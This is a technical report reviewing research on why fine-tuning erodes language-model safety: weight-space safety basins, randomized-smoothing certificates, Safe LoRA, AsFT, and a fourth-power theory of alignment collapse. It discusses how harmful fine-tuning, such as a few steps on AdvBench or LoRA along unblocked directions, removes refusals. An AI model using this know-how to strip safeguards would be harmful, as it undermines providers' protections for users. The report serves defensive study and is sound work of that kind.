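The plotted basin is a two-dimensional slice through a space with billions of dimensions, so a wide basin guarantees nothing about other directions. Peng and colleagues proposed its width as an indicator of risk. Four chat models in their study had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5% on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, too close together to predict much about which would stay safest under fine-tuning. Their measure, VISAGE, averages the safety margin over many randomly altered copies of each model.

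Chen and colleagues extended the experiment to other abilities. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general ability (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench). For each model they drew a direction δ with independent standard Gaussian entries, then tested the weights θ0 + αδ for a range of α. Each weight therefore typically changes by about α.

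All three models performed almost as before up to some α and then quickly lost every ability. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general ability, while in Mistral it was much narrower. Larger models also had wider basins, and the basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves don't show actual harmful-response rates.

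An earlier version of *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-7B has an average AdvBench safety score of at least 0.94 when noise with standard deviation σ = 0.003 is added to each weight. This measure of the model's safety basin comes from testing noisy copies and applying the Clopper–Pearson bound with a 1% chance of error. If every noisy copy passed, 75 independent draws would be enough to support the 0.94 figure (this report's calculation). The revised version claims with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions preserve the AdvBench score at σ = 0.01.

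### The worst direction and the directions of fine-tuning

Such a test can easily miss a few very harmful directions, as with the random probes of GPT-2. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for one directly, adjusting δ by gradient steps that raised the loss and rescaling it after each step to the length of a random direction. Along the resulting directions, all four abilities in all three models were already at their worst at the smallest α plotted.

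These plots are too coarse to show where the fall begins. For Qwen they extend to α = 0.03, and even α = 0.001 corresponds to a weight distance of about 87. The search also shows only that at least one direction is this bad, and a better search might find a worse one.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues tested weights along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to each of three fine-tuned versions. The basin in the direction of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official variant, was much like the random one. The basin was narrower and had steeper sides in the direction of a version trained for one epoch on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The model lost all its abilities almost at once when its weights were moved towards those of a version trained for only 10 steps on AdvBench.

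The third model answered everything with phrases like "Sure, here is" and no real content. It had stopped refusing, but it would have been little use to an attacker. A low safety score in these experiments can therefore mean either that a model is dangerous or that it no longer gives useful answers.

### How noise limits the slope

Let $J(\theta)$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model with weights θ handles safely. The smoothed score is its average under noise:

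$$\bar J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[J(\theta+\epsilon)],\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Fine-tuning from θ0 to θ moves the centre of the noise distribution. If the centre moves by much less than σ, the old and new distributions overlap almost completely, so the model's score averaged over the noise can hardly change, even if $J$ itself jumps abruptly between nearby weight settings.

The exact limit comes from the slope of $\bar J$ in a direction $u$ of length 1:

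$$\partial_u\bar J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[J(\theta+\epsilon)\,(u\cdot\epsilon)].$$

The formula doesn't contain the slope of $J$, because the derivative falls on the smooth Gaussian density. The expectation is largest if $J$ is 1 whenever $u\cdot\epsilon$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Since $u\cdot\epsilon$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this maximum is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the first theorem:

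$$|\bar J(\theta)-\bar J(\theta_0)|\ \le\ \frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This Lipschitz constant is proved, whereas earlier methods had to estimate one. It also holds for models that always pick their most likely token, even though their unsmoothed scores can jump as the weights change. At σ = 0.003 the constant is about 133, so the smoothed score can change by at most 0.1 when the weights move a distance of up to 0.00075.

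The second theorem is stronger because it also uses the original model's smoothed score, $p=\bar J(\theta_0)$:

$$\bar J(\theta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The closer $p$ is to 1, the further the weights can move before the guarantee becomes weak.

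Both theorems come from work on image classifiers, where the noise is added to the image. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) had already added noise to the weights instead, to protect watermarks. The watermark is a set of images that the owner trains a network to give prearranged, usually wrong, labels. If a suspected copy gives the same labels, the owner has evidence of theft. The certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy on those images unless the thief moves the weights by more than a stated distance.

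### The certified radius for Qwen2.5-7B

The table shows values calculated for this report from the second theorem, with σ = 0.003. Chen and colleagues plot the case $p$ = 0.9. The right-hand column is for a hypothetical model that handles 99.9% of the list safely under noise.

| Weight distance | Guaranteed safe share, p = 0.9 | Guaranteed safe share, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
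| 0.001 | 83% | 99.7% |
| 0.002 | 73% | 99.2% |
| 0.004 | 48% | 96.1% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 40% |

For $p$ = 0.9, the guarantee falls to 50% at a distance of 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038. For the reported $p$ of 0.94, it falls to 50% at 0.0047. With $p$ = 0.999, a provider could allow a distance of about 0.0031 and still keep the harmful-response rate below 2%.

These guarantees are informative for a 7-billion-parameter language model, even when fine-tuning can change every weight. They cover the earlier job of a hundred clipped gradient-descent steps, which moves the weights by at most 0.001. But such a job would teach the model very little, because if the gradient has length 1, moving 0.001 along it lowers the training loss by only about 0.001. Adam at the same settings can move the weights by 87, far more than the guarantees cover.

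The certified radius is only 0.0038, even though the noise has a length of about 260, because the noise is spread across many directions. It changes each of 7.6 billion weights by about 0.003, which gives a total length of $0.003\times\sqrt{7.6\times10^9}\approx260$, but in any single direction it typically extends only 0.003. An attacker needs to move the weights in just one direction, and a move of 0.01 is more than three standard deviations of the noise in that direction. Noise in the other directions doesn't mask this shift. The basin's length is therefore about 68,000 times the certified radius, a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$.

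More testing increases the radius only slowly. A million independent draws without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that $p$ is at least 0.9999954. The guarantee would then stay above 50% up to a distance of about 0.013, only 3.5 times the radius for $p$ = 0.9.

A larger model may not help much either. If the basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 allows twice as much noise per weight, its certified radius doubles. But the distance Adam can cover in a given number of steps grows with $\sqrt d$, so it roughly doubles too.

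### How far real fine-tunes move

Chen and colleagues measured the distance between several pairs of models. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per weight, calculated here for 7.6 billion weights.

| Original model and fine-tune | Weight distance | Change per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model and its own base model | 25.98 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench, learning rate 0.00005 | 26.91 | 0.0003 |
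| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, learning rate 0.00002 | 37.87 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca, learning rate 0.00005 | 100.87 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 | 0.0017 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version distilled by DeepSeek | 358.99 | 0.0041 |

The shortest distance is nearly 7,000 times the certified radius. At the distance of the AdvBench fine-tune, the second theorem's lower bound on the safe share is still positive, but it starts with more than 17 million zeros after the decimal point.

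The AdvBench figure can also be used to check the earlier estimate for Adam. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 could move 7.6 billion weights a distance of about 44. If the model in the table is the one Chen and colleagues trained for 10 steps, it moved 61% of that distance. The estimate for Adam may therefore not be very pessimistic for short harmful fine-tuning jobs.

The first row implies a limit on what any certificate of this kind could achieve, because a ball of radius 26 around the chat model contains the base model, the model before instruction and safety training. A sound certificate for that ball must allow for whatever the base model does with harmful requests. Better mathematics could extend the certified radius well beyond 0.0038, but a certificate based only on weight distance can't cover typical full fine-tunes and still guarantee the chat model's refusals unless the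 base model would also refuse.

A fine-tune's distance alone can't show whether it is safe, because the basin's size describes random directions. Chen and colleagues take that size to be 0.003 × √(7 billion), or about 251, and conclude from the same distances that all common fine-tunes lie inside the basin. They count this as support for their claim that benign fine-tuning within the basin preserves earlier abilities. But the DeepSeek model, at 359, lies outside, and the AdvBench model lost its refusals although it lies well inside.

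The claim about benign fine-tuning may still be right as an observation, but it doesn't come from the theorems, which don't distinguish between benign and harmful data. "Benign" here means training on data similar to the original training data. The only example is Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which kept its safety at a distance of 152 and was made by the company that trained the original model. Customers usually fine-tune on different kinds of data, which puts them closer to the Alpaca case, where the basin was narrower.

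The measurements also include a "guaranteed region" of 0.1 for every fine-tune, and every one of the fine-tunes lies outside it. Even 0.1 is too large, because it is 33 times σ, and at that distance the theorem's guarantee is practically zero for $p$ = 0.9 or 0.999.

### The noisy model and its average score

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a provider that relied on it would have to add fresh noise to the customer's fine-tuned weights when answering requests. Bansal and colleagues' certificate for watermarks also didn't apply without noise, although in experiments their watermarks without noise lasted longer than earlier ones. At σ = 0.003, noise should reduce Qwen2.5-7B's performance only slightly on abilities whose basins are wide enough. Coding had a narrower basin than safety, so programmers might notice a difference. Drawing billions of random numbers each time the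 service refreshes the weights also adds computation.

Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once, and they add a theorem for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, a single noisy copy satisfies

$$J(\theta+\epsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{\sigma}\right)-L\sigma\sqrt{2\log\tfrac1\delta}.$$

The δ here is a probability, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the raw score $J$. Smoothing was attractive because it didn't require this constant. Nobody has computed $L$ for Qwen2.5-7B, and it may not exist. For σ = 0.003 and 99% confidence, the last term is about 0.009$L$, so it stays below 0.05 only if $L$ is below about 5.5.

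A simpler argument avoids the unknown constant $L$. If the average harmful-response rate over all noise draws is at most 2%, then at most one draw in five can have a rate of 10% or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 2%. This bound is weaker than the one Chen and colleagues' formula would give if $L$ were small. A provider that draws fresh noise for every request needs neither argument, because the average over draws is then the probability of a harmful response.

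The score $J$ is also an average over a fixed test set, so the earlier cautions about averages and unlisted requests apply. The theorem allows a separate guarantee for each prompt, since $J$ can be the score on a single prompt. The provider would then have to estimate $p$ for each prompt and divide the permitted error among the estimates, as it would among several saved boxes.

Chen and colleagues also apply the theorem to changes in the prompt. Replacing one token with another has the same effect on that prompt as changing the first token's row of weights in the first layer to match the second's. If the distance between the two rows is less than the certified radius, the guarantee covers the replacement. In Qwen2.5-7B this held for only a small fraction of replacements, mostly among special or rarely used tokens and between versions of a word with and without a leading space. For most pairs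 of words, the certified radius is too small to cover swapping one for the other in a prompt.

### Why a better bound has to use the network's structure

The second theorem gives the best bound that can be proved from the facts it uses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight guarantee of this type, for noise added to images. Its proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so it carries over directly to noise added to weights.

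To see why the bound is tight, imagine a hypothetical score that depends on a single direction $u$ in weight space. It is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Place the boundary so that 90% of the noise around θ0 falls on the safe side, at a distance of 1.28σ. Now move the weights straight towards it. After a distance $R$, the share of noise on the safe side is exactly

$$\Phi(1.28-R/\sigma),$$

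which is the theorem's lower bound for $p$ = 0.9. At $R$ = 0.0038, the centre reaches the boundary and half the noisy copies are unsafe. Any method that knows only $p$ and σ has to allow for this score, so it can't promise more.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also defines a smoothing guarantee as one that holds for every function whose value is 0 or 1. Because the definition is this general, smoothing applies to a transformer as easily as to a small classifier, but the proof must also cover scores that no real transformer would produce.

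Qwen2.5-7B's safety score presumably doesn't have a flat boundary 0.0038 away. Proving this would require analysing how the model's layers turn weights into answers, which the layer-by-layer methods described earlier attempt to do. Measurements at more noise levels would add some information without that analysis, but they would still be averages over random directions, and the steepest direction contributes very little to those averages.

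The amount of noise can also differ between weights. The theorem still holds if each weight's change is divided by its own σ, so the certified distance is larger for weights in which the model tolerates heavier noise. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. But the noise the model can tolerate in a sensitive direction still limits the guarantee in that direction.

### Noise in the adapter only

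If a service permits only LoRA, the provider could add noise to the adapter alone. The theorem applies unchanged, with distance measured between adapter weights. The number of weights doesn't appear in the theorem, so any gain must come from the noise or the distance. The model may tolerate more noise per adapter weight, and fine-tuning moves an adapter a shorter distance because it has fewer weights.

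A rough calculation suggests the first gain is modest. Suppose a rank-8 adapter has scaling factor 2, with $B$ starting at zero and the entries of $A$ at about 0.009. Adding noise of 0.022 to every entry of $A$ and $B$ changes each entry of the merged matrix by about 0.003, the level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. For $p$ = 0.9, the certified radius would be about 0.028. This assumes that the model tolerates low-rank noise no worse than independent noise of the same size, which is doubtful because low-rank changes can amplify some signals much more.

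The second gain is larger. The 200-step LoRA run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Scrivens reported moved its adapter by 2.583, about 90 times the estimated radius, whereas the full fine-tunes above exceeded their radii by factors of thousands. Chen and colleagues added noise to all the weights, so how much noise an adapter tolerates still has to be measured. Covering a run like Scrivens's would require a tolerance much above 0.022, and the merged noise grows roughly with the square of σ once σ exceeds the initial size of $A$.

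### Training a model to tolerate more noise

The certified radius is proportional to σ, so a model trained to tolerate more noise would have a larger radius. Chen and colleagues propose changing the optimizer so that each step adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies the update to the clean ones. This trains the model to do well on average over the region the noise covers.

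Chen and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model. They trained two versions, one with σ = 0.005 and one with σ = 0.01, for four epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied conversations and instructions. Both versions could still hold a basic conversation at a noise level that made the original model produce incoherent text. They conclude that one can easily make the basins five times as wide.

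Both versions performed only about as well as a model trained on UltraFeedback from scratch, so they had lost most of the benefit of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the noise during pre-training instead, when a model acquires most of its abilities. They could not train larger models this way because it required too much memory.

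Even without that loss, a fivefold gain would only raise the radius for $p$ = 0.9 from 0.0038 to about 0.019, which is still some 1,400 times shorter than the distance the AdvBench fine-tune moved the weights. To keep the guarantee at 50% over that distance, Qwen2.5-7B would need to perform well with noise of about 21 in every weight, even though typical weights are only around 0.01.

Bansal and colleagues could train an image classifier, ResNet-18, with much heavier noise, up to σ = 1, because the noisy network only had to recognise the watermark images. The owner adds noise only when checking for theft, so ordinary users get the network without it. The noise-free network still lost accuracy on normal images, and they recovered part of the loss by training for five epochs before introducing the watermark. A language-model provider would have to answer every customer request with the noisy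 model, so both its refusals and its useful abilities would have to survive the noise.

Chen and colleagues hope that very large models can learn new tasks without leaving the certified region. They argue that a network's capacity depends mainly on its number of weights, $d$, and cite a bound for two-layer networks that grows with $d\sigma^2$ when each weight is limited to about $\sigma$. But the certificate limits the total distance across all weights to about $\sigma$. If every weight moves equally, each can move by only $\sigma/\sqrt d$, and $d\sigma^2$ in the bound becomes $\sigma^2$. For Qwen2.5-7B at $\sigma = 0.003$, this reduces it from about 68,000 to 0.000009.

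The second theorem treats old and new abilities differently. Suppose that, under noise, a model handles 99% of harmful requests safely and answers half of a customer's questions correctly. If fine-tuning moves the weights by σ, the safe share is still at least 91%, while the customer's accuracy could rise to as much as 84%. The theorem therefore allows learning with limited damage, but it doesn't show that any weight change within that distance would achieve the 84%.

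## Keeping updates away from safety-relevant directions: the fourth-power result

The smoothing certificate for Qwen2.5-7B covers a weight distance of only about 0.0038, because it must allow for safety falling steeply in every direction. If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, a provider could forbid movement along those and let customers move the weights much further along the others.

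Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the part of a weight change lying along the sensitive directions and discards the rest. A service could impose a null-space constraint by replacing each customer's change $\Delta\theta$ with $(I-P)\Delta\theta$, which has no sensitive part. To turn this constraint into a certificate, the provider would have to prove that changes along the remaining directions are harmless over the whole distance a customer can move the weights.

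### Safe LoRA and AsFT

Two published methods get their directions from the provider's own safety training. Hsu and colleagues' *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts the weights of an unaligned model, usually the base version, from those of the aligned chat model. This gives a matrix $V$ for each layer. The method then projects the customer's finished LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto the space that $V$ spans:

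$$\Delta W\ \leftarrow\ \hat C\,\Delta W,\qquad \hat C=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

The method keeps the part of the update that resembles safety training, whereas a null-space constraint removes the part that endangers safety. To preserve what the customer's model has learned, the method changes only the layers where the projected update points in a very different direction from the original.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5, and the original model scored 1.058. Task quality is a chat benchmark score out of 10 in the first and third rows, and a measure of word overlap with reference summaries in the second.

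| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Task quality, LoRA | Task quality, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.297 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The geometry may not explain these good results. The matrices that received adapters in Llama-2-7B are square. For a square $V$, the inverse in the formula exists only if $V$ is invertible, and $\hat C$ is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The measured effect of $\hat C$ must therefore come from something else, such as rounding error or a substitute for the inverse.

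The faster version, which gave the harmfulness score of 1.055, uses $C=VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of all the entries of $V$. It also rescales the update, so it is not a projection. Averaged over all directions, it multiplies an update by $\|V\|_F/4096$. If Llama 2's chat and base versions differ by about 0.0003 per weight, as Qwen2.5-7B's do, that factor is also about 0.0003. The method may therefore work largely by deleting most of the update in the layers it changes. In the first row, where it changed every layer, the harmfulness score and the chat score (6.34, against 6.31) both returned almost exactly to the original model's. Deleting the adapter from the same layers would be a useful comparison.

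*AsFT* works during training instead of afterwards. It takes the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights as its safe direction and adds a penalty for movement orthogonal to it:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-\hat C)\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

In its experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to classify news on 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. The average harmful-response rate was 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 83.3%, 81.0% and 83.8%, respectively. AsFT's harmful-response rate was higher with some kinds of harmful data, such as examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, where it was 14.4%, compared with 37.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

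The evidence that the orthogonal directions are the dangerous ones is weaker. *AsFT* concludes that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to the safe direction because their cosine similarity with it is 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. But two independent random directions in a space of 6.7 billion weights typically have a similarity of about 0.00001. Both figures are larger than that, so neither is unusually small, and the random baseline is hard to interpret.

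The penalty's formula has the same difficulty. If the safe direction is an invertible square matrix for each layer, the penalty is zero. If it is one long vector, the penalty covers every direction but one, which makes it almost a penalty on weight distance. In either case it is a penalty rather than a limit, and neither method has a proved bound on harm.

### The random-update calculation

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define sensitive directions more precisely. They measure safety by a utility $u(\theta)$, the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of ideal responses. They assume that the original model already matches the distribution of ideal responses exactly. The loss of utility, $\Delta u=u(\theta_0)-u(\theta)$, is then the average KL divergence on the safety prompts, with the original model named first. For a small weight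 change,

$$\Delta u\ \approx\ \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in weight space changes the model's output probabilities. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Moving a distance $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\lambda s^2/2$ nats. The sensitive subspace is spanned by the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

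Now suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights a distance η in a random direction. In a model with $n$ weights, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u]\ \approx\ \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Suppose a model with 7.6 billion weights has 1,000 equally sensitive directions and no others that matter. A random update then does one 7.6-millionth of the damage of an update of the same length inside the sensitive subspace. This calculation makes ordinary fine-tuning look almost perfectly safe.

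The protection depends on the sensitive subspace being tiny. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 3% is about 200 million weights. If all of those are sensitive, 3% of a random update's squared length would fall on them, and the protection factor would drop from 7.6 million to about 33.

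Fine-tuning updates aren't random either, but the first gradient of a benign task might still be nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues ask whether later gradients would stay nearly orthogonal.

### Three conditions

Their answer depends on three properties, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition. The gradient of the customer's training loss at θ0 is written $g$. The matrix of second derivatives of that loss, written $H$, gives the change in the gradient as the weights move.

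**Low-rank sensitivity** means that the $d$ most sensitive directions all have eigenvalues of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues sum to at most a small number ε.

**Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient has almost no sensitive part: $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.

**Curvature coupling.** Following the gradient turns the path towards the sensitive directions:

$$\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

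The vector $Hg$ is the path's initial acceleration. $P$ projects this vector onto the sensitive directions, and $F^{1/2}$ weights each of those directions by the square root of its eigenvalue. The number γ is large if the path bends strongly towards directions in which safety is fragile.

### From an orthogonal start to a fourth-power loss

The theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights move at velocity $-g(\theta)$. Differentiating again gives an acceleration of $Hg$ at the start, so for short times

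$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3),$$

where $O(t^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $t^3$. Next, apply $P$. Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly vanish, and the movement into the sensitive subspace is about $\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$. The loss is quadratic in that movement, and squaring $t^2$ gives $t^4$:

$$\Delta u\ \gtrsim\ \frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

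A model with two weights shows where the acceleration comes from. Suppose safety depends only on $b$, with a loss of $fb^2/2$, and the customer's training loss is $-a+c\,ab$, with both weights starting at 0. At first, changing $b$ doesn't affect the training loss, so training only increases $a$. Once $a$ is positive, lowering $b$ also reduces the training loss. At time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $fc^2t^4/8$. With $f=1$ and $c=0.1$, the safety loss is 0.00125 at $t=1$ and 0.0201 at $t=2$.

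Because the loss grows with the fourth power of training time, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the loss were 0.001 nats after 50 steps, it would be 0.016 after 100 and 0.256 after 200. At about 250 steps it would pass 0.64 nats, the divergence in the earlier example of a model that goes from complying 1% of the time to 50%. A provider that tested the model after 50 and 100 steps would see almost nothing wrong. This could explain why ordinary fine-tunes, such as the Dolly run that Wang and colleagues tracked, can weaken safety slowly at first and then quickly.

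### Gaps in the argument

The result is a lower bound on damage, but a certificate needs an upper bound. To get one, a provider would have to know the largest coupling that any customer's data could produce anywhere along the path, and bound all the terms the expansion leaves out. Customers can also break the second condition with harmful training data, which may push directly along sensitive directions. The loss then grows as $t^2$ from the start, which is much faster than $t^4$ at short times.

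Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only if the three conditions hold, and they don't prove that benign tasks usually meet those conditions. The loss can also occur without harm. They assume the original model's responses are ideal, so a model that starts refusing in different words loses utility.

Springer and colleagues show that the original model doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the utility loss is at least the quadratic formula minus a cubic error. But a model that isn't at its safety optimum could violate this weaker condition too, since a small weight change might make it safer.

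The published corollary states the loss as at least proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts λ twice. The third condition defines γ with the factor $F^{1/2}$, so γ already contains the square root of the steepness. In the two-weight model, $\gamma=c\sqrt f$, and the loss is $\gamma^2t^4/8$ with no further factor. At $f=100$ the extra λ would overstate it a hundredfold. The proof in the appendix ends with $\gamma^2t^4$, as it should. (The λ would be right if γ measured the acceleration without the weighting, as the informal statement in the introduction suggests.)

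A more serious problem is that the proof fails at short times. The quadratic formula for the loss has an error of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. Since the weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, the proof subtracts a term of order $t^3$ from one of order $t^4$. As $t$ approaches zero, the $t^3$ term is larger, and the lower bound becomes negative. If the error is at most $Kt^3$, the bound is guaranteed to be positive only when $t > 8K/\gamma^2$, and by then the expansion may no longer be accurate. The proof therefore doesn't establish the corollary, which is stated for all times up to some $t_0$.

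A finer expansion recovers the fourth power in one case. Suppose that moving along $g$ changes none of the output probabilities on the safety prompts, to first order. The $t^2$ and $t^3$ terms then both vanish, leaving (calculated here)

$$\Delta u=\frac{t^4}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s\cdot Hg+g^{\top}(\nabla^2\log p)\,g\big)^2\Big]+O(t^5).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a response, $s$ is the gradient of its logarithm, and the average runs over the original model's responses. The first term in the bracket is the curvature coupling, and its average square is at least $\gamma^2$. The second term describes how the log-probability curves along $g$. The exponent is right in this case, but $\gamma$ alone doesn't determine the size of the loss, because the second term can add to the coupling or cancel it.

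If the first gradient has a small sensitive part, the drift it causes grows as $t$ and at first exceeds the drift from curvature. The curvature drift becomes larger only after a time of about $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}/\gamma$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. In a real training run, the loss might therefore grow as $t^2$, then as $t^4$, and then differently once the expansion fails.

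Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so even if the raw gradient is orthogonal to the sensitive directions, the resulting update generally isn't. A provider using Adam would therefore need to check the update rather than the raw gradient.

The theorem describes unrestricted gradient flow, so it doesn't cover a service that enforces the constraint. If the service removes the sensitive part of every step, using the same $P$ throughout, the weights never move along the sensitive directions. In the two-weight model this means freezing $b$, and the safety loss stays at zero. Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections give only temporary protection, because the sensitive subspace turns as the weights move. That is plausible, but it remains a conjecture for projection at every step. Their theorem about a turning subspace still follows an unrestricted path, and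 it yields a positive bound only if the effect of turning, ρ, is less than half of γ (the paper states the condition as ρ less than γ).

### Experiments with seven datasets

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They first estimated $F$ for each weight matrix from gradients on 100 safe responses, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the first condition requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the model, so only the fall within those 100 is evidence for the condition.

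They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the responses to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

| Training data | Qwen3, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School maths, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
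| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Financial advice that is too risky | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

According to the paper, all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA ended at 1.10, slightly below the original model. Those two runs showed no measurable damage for the theory to explain.

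Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, $\Delta W^{\top}F\,\Delta W$, from each compressed weight change to predict harmfulness. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the quadratic formula for the loss. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful data than for the three benign sets. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the benign sets, although they raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. A provider would most need a warning in this case, because a content filter would probably miss these examples. Because the calculation needs the finished weight change, a provider could use it to screen a tuned model before testing but not a dataset before training.

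With LoRA, the score didn't show the same clear relationship with harmfulness, and this is the more important result for a service that trains LoRA adapters. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix misses, or that the missing curvature term may matter more for LoRA.

None of the experiments measured curvature coupling, the condition that separates this theory from earlier ones, and none tracked the loss over training time, so the fourth power is untested. Springer and colleagues say that the curvature calculation takes too much computation, but the theorem needs only the product $Hg$, not the whole matrix $H$. Standard software can compute this product with a few times the computation needed for a gradient. Comparing the product with the 100 safety gradients would give an estimate of γ, which seems feasible at least for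 a model with 1.7 billion weights.

### Directions that a defence leaves open

A separate objection is that there may be too many harmful directions to block. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Anchor* on Llama-3.1-8B, using a restricted kind of LoRA with updates of the form $\Delta W=BA^{\top}$, where $A$ was a fixed random vector and $B$ was a trainable vector. They repeated the attack with eight different random choices of $A$. Every run produced a harmful-response rate above 65%, and the eight weight changes were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01.

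Their proof shows why harmful training is still possible when $A$ is random. If $G$ is the gradient of the harmful training loss with respect to $W$, the gradient with respect to $B$ is $GA$. This is zero only if $A$ lies in the null space of $G$, which a random vector almost never does unless $G$ is zero. So if $G$ is nonzero, a small step in $B$ can almost surely reduce the harmful loss. Lu and colleagues argue that the same holds for defences that block $k$ directions, if $k$ is much smaller than the dimension of the space, because a random $A$ will almost surely have a component outside the span of the blocked directions.

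That last step also needs the assumption that the gradient has a part outside the blocked set. Counting dimensions can't guarantee this, because a few well-chosen directions might contain the whole gradient. The proof also doesn't show how far the loss can fall. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the eight runs to support the claim that attacks succeed.

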